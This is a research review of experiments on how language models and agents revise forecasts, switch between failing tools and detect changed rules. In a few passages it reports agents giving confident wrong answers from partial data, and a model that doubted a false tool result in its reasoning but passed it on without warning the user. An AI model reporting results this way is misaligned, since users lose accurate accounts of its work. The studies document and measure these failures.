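Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave this test to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They adapted an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues had run with about 207 people. The series has a long-run average of zero, and its random shocks have a standard deviation of 20. The model reads the last 40 values as text and predicts the next two changes, then sees the next value and predicts again. Each of the model's figures in the table is a slope from 1,248 pairs of errors and revisions. The second column gives the theoretical slope for a forecaster who always repeats the latest value.

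| Persistence | Repeating the latest value | Qwen3-32B | With a warning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.44 | −0.07 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | −0.30 | −0.37 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.22 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.16 | −0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.15 | −0.03 |

The original model overreacted significantly at all six levels of persistence, and most strongly where shocks fade fastest. Afrouzi and colleagues had found the same pattern in people. At a persistence of zero, the best forecast is always zero, but the model's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the series. Forecasts that vary this much have nearly double the average squared error of always forecasting zero.

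The wording of the question may explain some of this. Gao and colleagues asked for the predicted change from the latest value, because people looking at a chart seem to start from its last point. A model that answers "no change" therefore repeats the latest value, which gives a slope close to the measured one at low persistence. But the wording can't explain the result at a persistence of 1, where "no change" is the right answer and the model still scored −0.26.

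The model may have extrapolated the latest movement, or its forecasts may have scattered at random around sensible values. Scatter alone makes the slope negative, because a forecast that happens to be too high raises the revision and lowers the error. At a persistence of 1, forecasts that were right on average but scattered with a standard deviation of about 15 would give the measured slope. The test therefore shows that the model's revisions were too large, but not that the latest observation caused all of the excess.

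### What fine-tuning changed

Instructions helped only a little. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor left the slopes almost unchanged. Adding a paragraph that defined extrapolation and told the model to avoid it moved the slopes closer to zero, mostly at high persistence, but all six remained significantly negative.

Gao and colleagues then trained the model on about 30,000 examples from new series, using the mathematically best forecast as the correct answer. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the total. After training, none of the six slopes differed significantly from zero. At a persistence of zero, the standard deviation of the forecasts fell from 18.9 to 4.0, which is clearer evidence of improvement than the slope.

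The two-step forecasts improved less. At zero persistence, more than half of them were above 10, although the best forecast was still zero. The slope doesn't show this because the constant a in the fitted line absorbs any fixed offset.

The training and test series also had the same six levels of persistence, and the persistence never changed partway through a series. Although the experiment did not test this, such training could make a model slow to respond when a process does change, because every example rewards predictions that treat the rule as fixed.

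A second task used real monthly returns of large American companies. When a share's return was 10 percentage points higher in one month, the original model forecast a return about 3.9 points higher the next month, but actual returns were about 0.5 points lower. After fine-tuning on returns from 2001 to 2011, the model forecast a return 1.2 points lower. The direction was now right, but the predicted reversal was about two and a half times as strong as the actual one in the test years, 2016 to 2024. The reversal may have been stronger in the training years, in which case the model learned a pattern that later weakened.

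Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, had less success with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their models played a household or a chief executive who expects 3% growth and then hears news about their own finances and the national economy. Fine-tuning made the answers less variable, but the weights on the old expectation and the news still did not add up to one, as the standard Kalman filter requires. This benchmark is weaker than Gao and colleagues' because the prompt does not include the reliability of each piece of news.

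### How long models expect a shock to last

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of series but measured how much a model's forecasts change with the latest value. If a model's forecast rises by 6 on average when the latest value is 10 higher, its *perceived persistence* is 0.6. Random scatter in the forecasts does not bias this measure, so it separates overreaction to the latest value from inconsistency.

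Bini and colleagues showed six models charts of 40 past values. The one-step-ahead forecasts of the larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, implied a persistence close to the true one at every level. The forecasts of the models they class as smaller, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, implied too much persistence, especially when the true value was low, as people's forecasts also do.

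The larger models also made errors when forecasting five steps ahead. With a true persistence of 0.4, only 1% of a shock remains after five steps. A forecaster who believes it is 0.7 expects 17% to remain, so an error that looks moderate for the next step becomes large over a longer horizon. Agents that plan several steps ahead need these longer-range forecasts.

Telling the larger models what type of process they were looking at made their one-step forecasts worse, whereas Afrouzi and colleagues found that the same information had no effect on people. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra text overloaded the models. Their results show that overreaction is not universal, even among models from 2023 and 2024. They don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues' results, since the models were different and saw charts instead of lists of numbers.

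### Paying attention to the signal and neglecting the system

People overreact in some environments and underreact in others. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) attributes this to *system neglect*. People respond mainly to the signal in front of them and only secondarily to the system that produced it, including how often the system changes and how noisy its signals are.

For the calendar tool, two failures in a row make a break 39% probable if breaks are fairly common, but only 6% probable if they are ten times rarer. Someone who thinks mainly about the two failures might say 20% in both cases, and so underreact when breaks are common and overreact when they are rare.

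In three experiments, Massey and Wu found that participants underreacted most often in unstable environments with precise signals and overreacted most often in stable environments with noisy signals. Participants adjusted for these differences between environments, but too little.

*Demand Forecasting Behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) found the same pattern in forecasts of product demand. Demand was subject to both temporary random shocks, which are noise, and permanent ones, which change its underlying level. The experiment varied the size of the two separately (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023, *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*). Stable environments had no permanent shocks.

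### Too much revision in one world, too little in the other

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated the demand experiment with eleven language models and estimated each one's learning rate. The ideal rate is 0 in the stable world and 0.94 in the unstable one, based on the Kalman formula with permanent shocks four times as large as temporary ones.

All eleven models revised too much in the stable world and too little in the unstable one. The table gives the rates for the four models that Zhang and colleagues report in detail. For each rate, it also shows how far the average squared error of a forecaster that always used that rate would exceed the lowest possible.

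| Forecaster | Rate, stable world | Extra squared error | Rate, unstable world | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0% | 0.94 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 8% | 0.26 | 103% |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 9% | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.36 | 22% | 0.71 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.40 | 25% | 0.52 | 24% |
| People | 0.59 | 42% | 0.89 | 0.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B revises too much in the stable world and too little in the unstable one, so no single change to its learning rate would correct both errors. Halving the rate, for example, would improve its forecasts in the stable world and worsen them in the unstable one. To improve in both, it has to recognise which world it is in by working out whether its past errors came from noise or from lasting changes. The opposite errors are therefore direct evidence that it doesn't distinguish noise from lasting changes well enough, rather than that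 it overreacts in general.

The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it may seem, however, because the ideal rates lie close to the ends of the usual scale. A rate below 0 makes no sense, so almost any mistake in the stable world counts as overreaction. Similarly, most mistakes in the unstable world count as underreaction. A small positive rate in the stable world may even be reasonable for a forecaster that isn't sure the level is fixed, because the ideal rate rises quickly from zero with any drift.

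The difference between a forecaster's two rates is more informative. It should be 0.94, but it was 0.30 for people, 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.17 for GPT-4, and about 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. All of them responded to the kind of world they were in, but far too weakly.

People and models also lost accuracy in different conditions. People lost much more in the stable world than in the unstable one, as Kremer and colleagues had found in the original experiment. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 lost little in the stable world, but their squared errors in the unstable world would be 68% to 103% above the minimum, so by this measure chasing noise was the smaller of their two problems.

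These models are old by late-2026 standards, and none used a built-in reasoning mode, so their exact rates are a poor guide to what current models would do. More recent evidence on overreaction comes from a different kind of task.

### Newer models planning chemistry experiments

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested how well GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 could find good combinations of ingredients and conditions. In one task, the model could try 50 of 1,728 ways to run a chemical reaction, five at a time. The result for each combination came from a fixed table, so the environment did not change during the search.

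Another model read the tested model's reasoning at each step and estimated the probability it gave each option, such as a particular solvent, of being in the best combination. Akke and colleagues then checked whether these beliefs moved more than they should. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its next revision, because it would already have made any revision it could foresee. So, on average, the squared movement of its beliefs equals the reduction in its uncertainty.

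Suppose an agent thinks that two solvents are equally likely to be the best. Its uncertainty, measured as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, is 0.50. A good result for one solvent moves the probabilities to 80% and 20%. The movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and the uncertainty also falls by 0.18, to 0.32. If the next result moves the probabilities back to 50% each, the total movement is 0.36, but the uncertainty is back at 0.50. This can happen to a rational agent by chance, but an agent whose beliefs regularly swing like this without becoming more certain is overreacting.

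All five models overreacted in every dataset that Akke and colleagues could analyse this way. Beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones, which suggests that the first few results replaced most of the models' prior beliefs. Later updates were better calibrated.

Akke and colleagues found that errors in measuring a model's beliefs can produce false evidence of overreaction. If the estimate of a belief is too high at one step, it will probably be lower at the next, even if the belief has not changed. When they added such errors to the beliefs of a simulated, perfectly rational agent, the standard tests classified it as overreacting. Their corrected tests did not, but they still classified the language models as overreacting. Scatter in the forecasts similarly biases Gao and colleagues' slope toward overreaction.

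The correction assumes that reading errors are independent from one step to the next and average out to zero. The estimated beliefs were also overconfident, and Akke and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the tested models or from the model that read their reasoning. If the reading model regularly turned "probably" into near-certainty, it would exaggerate how much the beliefs moved. Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the combinations each model chose, and found the same overreaction. This check is weaker because a good experimenter varies its choices to learn more, even when its beliefs stay the same.

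### Overshooting a fixed target

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) describes a game in which several players, who can't communicate, each submit a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. In one version, the players learn after each round how far their total was from the target. The target stays fixed until the group reaches it or 15 rounds have passed.

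If the total is 20 too high, the group should lower it by 20. On average, human groups lowered it by about 15, while groups of language models overshot and lowered it by about 28. The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are fairly old.

An average overshoot of this size would not prevent a group from finding the target, since an error of 20 would become about −8, then 3, then −1. The larger problem was that the models kept changing their numbers even when the total was close. In groups of 10 to 17 people, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game, so the others had fewer changes to adjust to. No model did this. People also got faster over successive games, while most models did not. But when players learned only whether the total was too high or too low, models that reasoned first were faster than people in groups of two or three.

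The feedback in this game is exact, so the game has little to do with telling noise from change in the usual sense. Each player fails to allow for the others correcting the same error. If three players each lower their number by 20, the total falls by 60. Agents that share a service could make the same mistake, for example by all leaving a slow server at once and overloading the next one.

Maini and colleagues also trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number more often. It could earn a reward only by staying and giving a coherent reason. After training, it stayed more often, which shows that constant switching is not a fixed property of language models. But this reward does not teach a model when to stay, and staying would be harmful after a real change.

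### Can a model both chase noise and cling to old choices?

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that models keep choosing a planet after it stops giving rewards. System neglect could account for some of the conflict, because the two kinds of test use different environments. A player that learns at the same moderate rate in both will underreact in a game full of reversals and overreact in a series that never changes. In the demand experiment, the same models made both errors. But system neglect doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B overreacted even when every shock was permanent, since it predicts underreaction when shocks last.

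A choice between two options can also hide an overreaction in a model's beliefs, because the choice either changes or stays the same, while a forecast can move a little at a time. In the planet game, one loss cuts Gemini-3-Flash's fitted value for a good planet to 0.18, but the model still chooses that planet if the other planet's value is near −0.6.

Choices also have wins and losses. A model that learns mainly from wins, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did, could chase lucky wins while ignoring evidence that its planet had turned bad. The forecasting studies can't reveal this imbalance because they combine upward and downward surprises into a single slope or rate, and neither direction counts as a loss.

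Whether the names in a task are meaningful seems to matter less. Akke and colleagues ran their tasks with the real chemical names, with generic names such as "ligand 1", and with unrelated words such as kinds of car and tree. The models overreacted to a similar degree in all three versions.

A model asked for a number may also stop revising it. Zhang and colleagues read Llama-3.3-70B's written reasoning in tasks about setting prices and production capacity, and found that it often settled on one quantity and justified repeating it as a response to uncertainty. They count this as a failure to imitate people, who adjust more from round to round. But repeating a choice can be correct, as in their auction task, where the buyers' valuations always come from the same distribution and a seller who has found the best minimum price should keep it.

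The chemistry study provides the most direct evidence that models can chase noise and cling to familiar options at the same time. The models' beliefs swung too far with new results, but their choices stayed close to combinations they had already tried, even though 92% of their reasoning records mentioned exploring. In a further test with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Akke and colleagues removed the list of past results from the prompt but let the models use a statistical tool that had learned from those results. The models then chose more combinations with uncertain outcomes, but this did not reliably improve the final result.

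## Do agents drop a tool that has stopped working?

In the planet game, a model had two options and little information besides wins and losses. An agent that chooses between tools also has their names and descriptions, the user's requests and a long record of its own calls. Ye's test of interchangeable tools keeps all of this the same and changes only which tools work.

### Ninety requests and three silent shifts

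Ye ran the models in Hermes Agent, an open-source *harness* (the software that gives a model its tools, runs its calls and returns the results). In the main experiment, a user asks the agent 90 times in a row to arrange a meeting. Fifteen tools can find a free slot. They are split into three groups of five, A, B and C, and only one group works at a time. A request counts as completed if the agent calls a working tool from these groups, looks up supporting information such as time zones, and does nothing the user hasn't asked for, such as sending the invitation.

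Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. After request 40, the session splits into three branches. A works again in the first, C works for the first time in the second, and B continues to work in the third, which is the no-change control. The first two branches split again in the same way after request 65. Each of the four models went through 16 of these sessions. A failed call shows only that it failed, and the whole record stays in the context.

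Ye calculates the accuracy score by taking the share of the agent's slot-finding calls that go to the working group in each period after a shift, then multiplying these shares together. If an agent makes 20 of 40 calls to the working group after the first shift and 30 of 40 after the second, its score is 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375.

Multiplying the shares identifies agents that never switched tools. An agent that stuck with A from the start would look perfectly adapted when A began working again, but its share for the period when B worked would be zero, and so would its score. But the score also penalizes extra calls heavily. An agent that calls one tool from every group at each request completes all its requests, yet its share is always one third, so it scores 0.11 after two shifts and 0.04 after three.

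### Settling on one group, or calling several

The table covers requests 41 to 65, just after the first split. "Share" is the fraction of slot-finding calls that went to the working group.

| Model | Completed: B continues | Completed: A returns | Completed: C is new | Share: B continues | Share: A returns | Share: C is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
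| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

All four models did worst when the working group was new. Compared with the control, completion fell by 11 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 28 to 41 points for the others.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to settle on one group early and stay there. In 12 of its 16 sessions, it had clearly settled on B before the split. When C replaced B in those sessions, it left C out of about a third of its requests and went back to B in each of those requests, which is perseveration in the strict sense. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite behaved similarly in the 10 sessions where it had settled on B.

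MiMo-V2.5 had settled on B in only 2 sessions and usually called both A and B. Because it was already calling A before A returned, its high share of calls to A afterward is little evidence that it adapted.

GPT-5.5 rarely kept to a fixed routine. In most requests it called the working group but also called others, so after the shift to C it completed 87% of requests but scored only 0.14. It completed only 69% when C first appeared after the later split. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in six smaller runs, also called several groups after the shift to C and completed 99% of requests.

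The patterns don't depend on this harness. Three of the models behaved in much the same way in a different one, though each had only four runs there.

### Is calling several tools a hedge?

GPT-5.5 may have noticed the change despite its low score, since an agent that knew exactly which group worked could still call the others as a precaution. Ye notes that redundant calls are a standard protection when results may be unreliable, and that they take time and use up rate limits.

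This insurance looks poor in the control branch, where GPT-5.5's share was only 0.52, so about half of its slot-finding calls went to groups that didn't work. By then A had not worked for at least 25 requests, and C had never worked. The agent could make fewer failed calls by trying the tool that worked last time and calling another only if it fails. With three groups, that means at most two failed calls after each shift and none in between, and it still completes every request. Calling everything at once would make more sense if the agent couldn't tell a good result from a bad one and had to compare several.

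GPT-5.5 made about two slot-finding calls for every useful one when nothing changed, and about four after the shift to C. Extra lookups are harmless, but an agent that books through a second service after a timeout may create a duplicate meeting. The first service may have already carried out the request before the agent received the timeout, as Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) point out in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*.

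GPT-5.5 may also have been unsure whether the groups did the same job, because their neutral descriptions left this out. Ye tested this in two other settings, one with four groups of tools for diagnosing software incidents and one with five for cloud storage. In one version, Ye described the groups as complementary and all necessary for a full picture. In the other, Ye described them as competing providers, any of which could do the task.

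Agents used fewer groups per request in the competing version in 53 of 64 matched pairs of runs. In the storage setting, GPT-5.5 went from using all five groups to an average of 1.15, and its score rose from 0.00 to 0.28. In the complementary version, the agents were doing what the descriptions recommended, so their near-zero scores don't show a failure to adapt. An agent that divides its calls equally among five groups can't score above 0.04 after two shifts.

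Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also narrowed its calls in the storage setting, from 3.5 groups to 1.2. But it mostly settled on a group that didn't work, and its score reached only 0.04.

### A rule that works because good tools never fail

Ye then added a rule to the prompt telling the agent to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, to switch groups as soon as that tool failed, and not to mix groups within a request. "Missed the working group" is the share of requests after a shift to a new working group in which the agent never called a tool from that group.

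| Model | Score, normal prompt | Score, with the rule | Missed the working group, normal prompt | Missed the working group, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

In one session with the rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried B, A and then C at the first request after the shift, found that C worked, and used only C from then on. So the two stronger models can follow the changes when the prompt tells them how. Part of GPT-5.5's gain comes directly from the instruction not to mix groups, since mixing them had kept its score low. The other two models hardly improved, but four models are too few to show that general ability explains the difference.

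The rule is well suited to this test because the working group never fails by chance. The program that answers the agent's calls accepts every call to the current group and rejects every call to the others. As in card sorting, a single failure from a tool that just worked therefore proves that the working group has changed.

Suppose instead that the good group succeeded on 90% of calls and the other two on 20%. An agent that left after every failure and picked one of the other groups at random would leave the good group after one in ten calls to it. In the long run, it would make a fifth of its calls to bad groups, and 24% of its calls would fail, compared with 10% if it always used the good group. An agent that left only after three failures in a row would make fewer than 1% of its calls to bad groups.

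After a real change, the patient agent would make about 9.5 calls to bad groups before it reached the good one, compared with 2.5 for the hasty agent. Under these assumptions, the hasty rule is better only if the good group changes more often than about once in 40 calls. The prompt fixes the choice of rule in advance by having the agent treat every failure as a change.

The no-change branches can't reveal this weakness, because the working tools never fail there either. The test measures whether agents drop a tool when the evidence against it is conclusive. Ye proposes adding random failures as a next step.

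### Giving up on a tool that still works

Studies with temporary errors show the opposite mistake. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested open models on failures that should clear by themselves, such as a dropped connection, where the right response was to repeat the same call. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did.

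Stronger models seem better at dropping a tool that has stopped working. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on tasks that chain several tools together. Some errors were temporary, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and others were permanent, such as "Tool Permanently Removed". The paper counted it as recovery if a model retried, switched to another tool or justified its decision to stop, whichever suited the case. When the prompt warned about failures, the models recovered from about 81% of the temporary errors but only 38% of the permanent ones.

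The agent can often tell from the messages which kind of failure has occurred, so it has much more information than in Ye's test. But the models may not have used this information to reach the high figure for temporary errors, since an agent that retried after every error would recover from all of them. Permanent errors are also harder to recover from, because the agent may have to find a new sequence of tools after recognising the problem.

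Clearer messages did not help in Ye's test. When failed tools returned a message saying they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's score on one path was 0.05, down from 0.06, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's also barely changed. Each model had only four or five runs, and the word "temporarily" may have encouraged the agents to keep trying the same group.

### Tools that return a wrong answer

A tool can also go wrong without reporting an error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They put a plausible mistake in the tools' results and counted how often the agent repeated it in its final answer. The tools were unreliable from the start, so the study doesn't test whether agents detect a change partway through. But an agent has to notice such errors before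 it can suspect that a tool has changed.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Repeated the tool's mistake | Repeated it despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 55% | 68% | 56% |
| Document summaries | 29% | 40% | 27% |
| Code | 85% | 36% | 34% |

The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) repeated the search tool's mistakes about half the time on a smaller set of questions. When they had known the answer, they repeated the mistakes in 33% to 40% of cases.

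Trusting a search result over memory is often sensible. If a model names one German chancellor from memory and the search names another, the search may be wrong or there may be a new chancellor. In this experiment, the altered results named a former chancellor. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly, as they should. But even for facts that never change, the models gave up a correct answer more than half the time. All 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after an altered search.

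An agent could not discover the mistake by searching again, because the researchers removed the correct answer from the altered results. The code tool was easier to check because it multiplied every number in a problem's output by the same factor. An agent that used it to print 1 would have seen the fault immediately.

Most agents were less likely to repeat an answer that was obviously wrong. When the search gave an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models repeated it 13% of the time. The source of a result also mattered, at least for code. Six models repeated 40% of the false outputs that came from the tool, but only 2% of the same outputs when the user supplied them in the prompt. However, the agents had a tool to call in only one of the two conditions, so trust in the tool may not explain the whole gap.

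Incomplete data is another fault that is easy to miss. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on real files and databases, making one tool call go wrong in each run. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended with a confident wrong answer. One agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750 because it had received half the rows. When the system refused access, 15% of runs ended with a wrong answer, and in 78% the agent admitted it had failed. With partial or garbled data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs, which suggests that they usually trusted the result.

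### Noticing a problem and acting on it

An agent that repeats a false result may or may not have noticed that something was wrong. Its final answer looks the same either way, so researchers have to read what it wrote before answering.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the two steps separately. Six models worked through tasks with several requests, and one tool call went wrong in each faulty run. Another model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91% of runs with an explicit error and 59% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 27% of runs where the call had succeeded, so the 59% includes some suspicion unrelated to the fault.

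The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one. The reasoning versions noticed problems 9 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones, but changed their next action 10 points more often. They were no better at finishing in the right state. Agents were counted as noticing a problem only if they mentioned it, which may put the reasoning models at a disadvantage if they do more of their checking before they write.

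Kraishan also ran each task twice without any fault, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63% of the time. After a wrong value, they matched 60% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of the wrong values affected only what the agent told the user, so a test that checks only the final files or bookings would miss them.

Agents can doubt a tool's result and still repeat it. Yang and colleagues examined 355 runs in which one reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-Think, had repeated a false result from the code tool. The model's written reasoning expressed doubt about the result or the tool in 88% of these runs and contained the correct answer in 73%, but none of the final answers included a warning to the user. The prompt included an instruction to use the tool, so the model may have treated the tool's output as the answer it was supposed to give.

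These percentages cover only runs in which the model repeated the mistake, so they don't show that doubt is useless. In other runs, doubt may have led the model to reject the result. GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning mentioned a problem in only 4% of the runs in which it repeated the mistake, but its developer provides summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and the summaries may leave out doubts.

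The models' internal activity also contains information that their answers don't always reflect. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of three models just after the first result from the code tool, and it separated correct from false results almost perfectly. The models didn't necessarily use this information, since a classifier can detect a difference that plays no part in a model's decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in simple grid worlds, where models often represented the situation more reliably than they acted on it.

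Some of Ye's agents noticed that their tools had failed and still didn't switch. In one session, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had used group A from the start and ignored the shifts to B and then C. At the first request after the second shift, it called two tools from A and wrote "All failed." It then took a time from a supporting tool, drafted the message and finished. It did the same for the next 24 requests. The workaround gave it something to put in the message, so it may have seen no need to look for a better tool.

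MiMo-V2.5 reacted more strongly in a similar session. It made eight calls to tools from A and B without trying C. It listed the failures in its reasoning, but took them to mean that nobody was free that morning, when the fault was in the tools. It then drafted a message asking for other days.

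## Do agents notice that the rules of their environment have changed?

A broken tool produces failures, but some changes leave every action working and only alter which one is best. Suppose an agent has learned that a colleague accepts morning meetings and declines afternoon ones. Then her schedule changes, and she starts declining morning meetings instead.

An agent that keeps proposing mornings may never have learned her original preference, so the new refusals look like all the others. It may have known the preference but attributed the new refusals to chance. Or it may have noticed a change and misread it, for instance as a new dislike of long meetings. The proposals look equally bad in each case, but the first problem requires better exploration, the second better monitoring, and the third better reasoning about the new evidence.

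### A hidden rule that changes halfway

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, tested eight models on 256 episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each episode, the agent decides 96 cases in 12 batches of eight. For each case, the agent sees eight numbers and picks one of four actions, ordered from the mildest intervention to the strongest.

Only three of the eight numbers matter. Each calls for either a stronger or a weaker intervention as it rises, and a hidden rule combines them. The rule may add them up, use only the weakest or the strongest one, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows these four possibilities, but not which one applies.

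Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 cases and see how many points each action would earn on them. These probes are optional and carry no penalty. After the agent answers a batch, it sees the points for each answer. The software then removes the batch's cases and the agent's answers from the context but keeps the points, so the probes are the only detailed evidence that remains.

After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces one of the three, another reverses direction, and the third stays the same. The best action then differs from the old one in about half of the remaining cases. The agent's prompt includes a warning that the rule "may or may not change" and that a sudden drop in points could be a sign of a change.

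The points depend only on the case and the action, so the feedback contains no noise. An agent that knew the first rule perfectly would have proof of a change at its first wrong answer, after about two cases on average. But an agent that has only partly learned the rule also makes mistakes when nothing has changed, which makes a change harder to detect, much as noise would. If it picks the best action 65% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three, it would be right about 38% of the time after the change. With one false alarm per 1,000 cases, the best detector working only from right and wrong answers would need about 27 cases, or more than three batches, to detect this drop.

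### One episode with GPT-6 Sol

In one episode, the agent schedules work orders in a factory. It can keep an order in its current place, move it within the same production line, authorize overtime, or reroute it to other machines. At first, the agent should take stronger action when more labour remains or machines are expected to take longer to repair, and weaker action when output on the line is rising. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol correctly identified all three factors and the direction of each one's effect.

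After the seventh batch, the forecast of machine downtime replaced the expected repair time in the rules. The effect of the output trend also reversed, so rising output now called for stronger action.

GPT-6 Sol probed before the next batch. Two of its probes differed only in the output trend, which was −1 in one and 1 in the other. With the higher trend, overtime earned 0.12 points instead of −0.08, and moving the order within its line earned 0.51 instead of 0.67. Rising output now favoured overtime, the stronger action. Since the feedback is exact, these two probes alone proved that the direction of the trend's effect had reversed. The differences in points were small because the agent had varied the trend by only 2, within a possible range of −16 to 16.

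The next batch included an order on a line with an output trend of −10.63. Under the old rule, a fall that steep called for strong action. GPT-6 Sol rerouted the order and received −0.33 points, the lowest of the four results. Moving the order within its line would have earned 0.50. The model had learned the first rule and noticed that something had changed. At the end of the episode, it correctly reported the new factor but still gave the old direction for the output trend.

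### Where each model went wrong

Wang and colleagues scale the scores so that random choices earn 0% on average and perfect ones earn 100%. They also ask the agent to name the factors and their directions just before the change and again at the end, and they keep these answers out of its later context. *Change recognition* measures how well the difference between the two answers matches the true change, in which one factor dropped out, one came in and one reversed. GPT-6 Sol's factory episode would earn 80%, because it got two of these three parts right and added nothing false.

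| Model | Score | Change recognition | Named exactly the right factors before the change | Same account before and after | Got the whole change right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67% | 64% | 44% | 12% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 48% | 38% | 22% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53% | 45% | 46% | 29% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 26% | 29% | 54% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 10% | 21% | 66% | 0% |
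| Gemma-4-12B | 21% | 10% | 11% | 44% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 14% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 6% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

Much of the trouble began before the rules changed, because the agents often hadn't identified which factors mattered. Even the best models named exactly the right factors in fewer than half of the episodes, usually because they left one out. An agent can't notice that a factor has reversed if it never identified that factor as relevant. Llama-3.1-8B instead named most of the eight numbers, which did little to narrow down the ones to watch.

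In 36% of the episodes with two completed accounts, the agent gave the same account both times. GPT-6 Luna did this in about two thirds of its episodes, so it often seems not to have noticed the change. Gemini-3.8-Flash did this in only 12%, but its revised account was completely right in only a fifth of its episodes.

The models found reversals harder to identify than replacements. Across all eight, they identified 34% of the factors that came in or dropped out, but 11% of those that reversed direction. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts a reversal only if the agent gave the right direction both before and after the change. But GPT-6 Sol's two probes show that an agent can also hold on to an old direction despite conclusive evidence against it.

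An agent may revise its account without noticing that the rule has changed. Llama-3.1-8B revised its account in two thirds of its episodes, although it had learned almost nothing about the first rule. Interpreting these figures requires comparing them with the same two accounts from episodes without a change. Wang and colleagues ran such episodes but asked for only one account, at the end, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. It also doesn't report how often agents that had fully learned the first rule failed to revise it, which would be the clearest measure of not noticing.

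### When nothing changed, or the evidence stayed visible

The episodes without a change are still useful for comparing scores. For the six models in the main comparison, removing the change raised the score by 6.2 points on average. Including Qwen3.5-9B, which gained almost nothing, lowers the average to 5.3. These runs did not include Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash.

These averages understate the harm because about half the batches in an episode come before the change, so the loss on the later batches is roughly twice as large. In the original runs, the six models that had learned something useful lost 27 points on average in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

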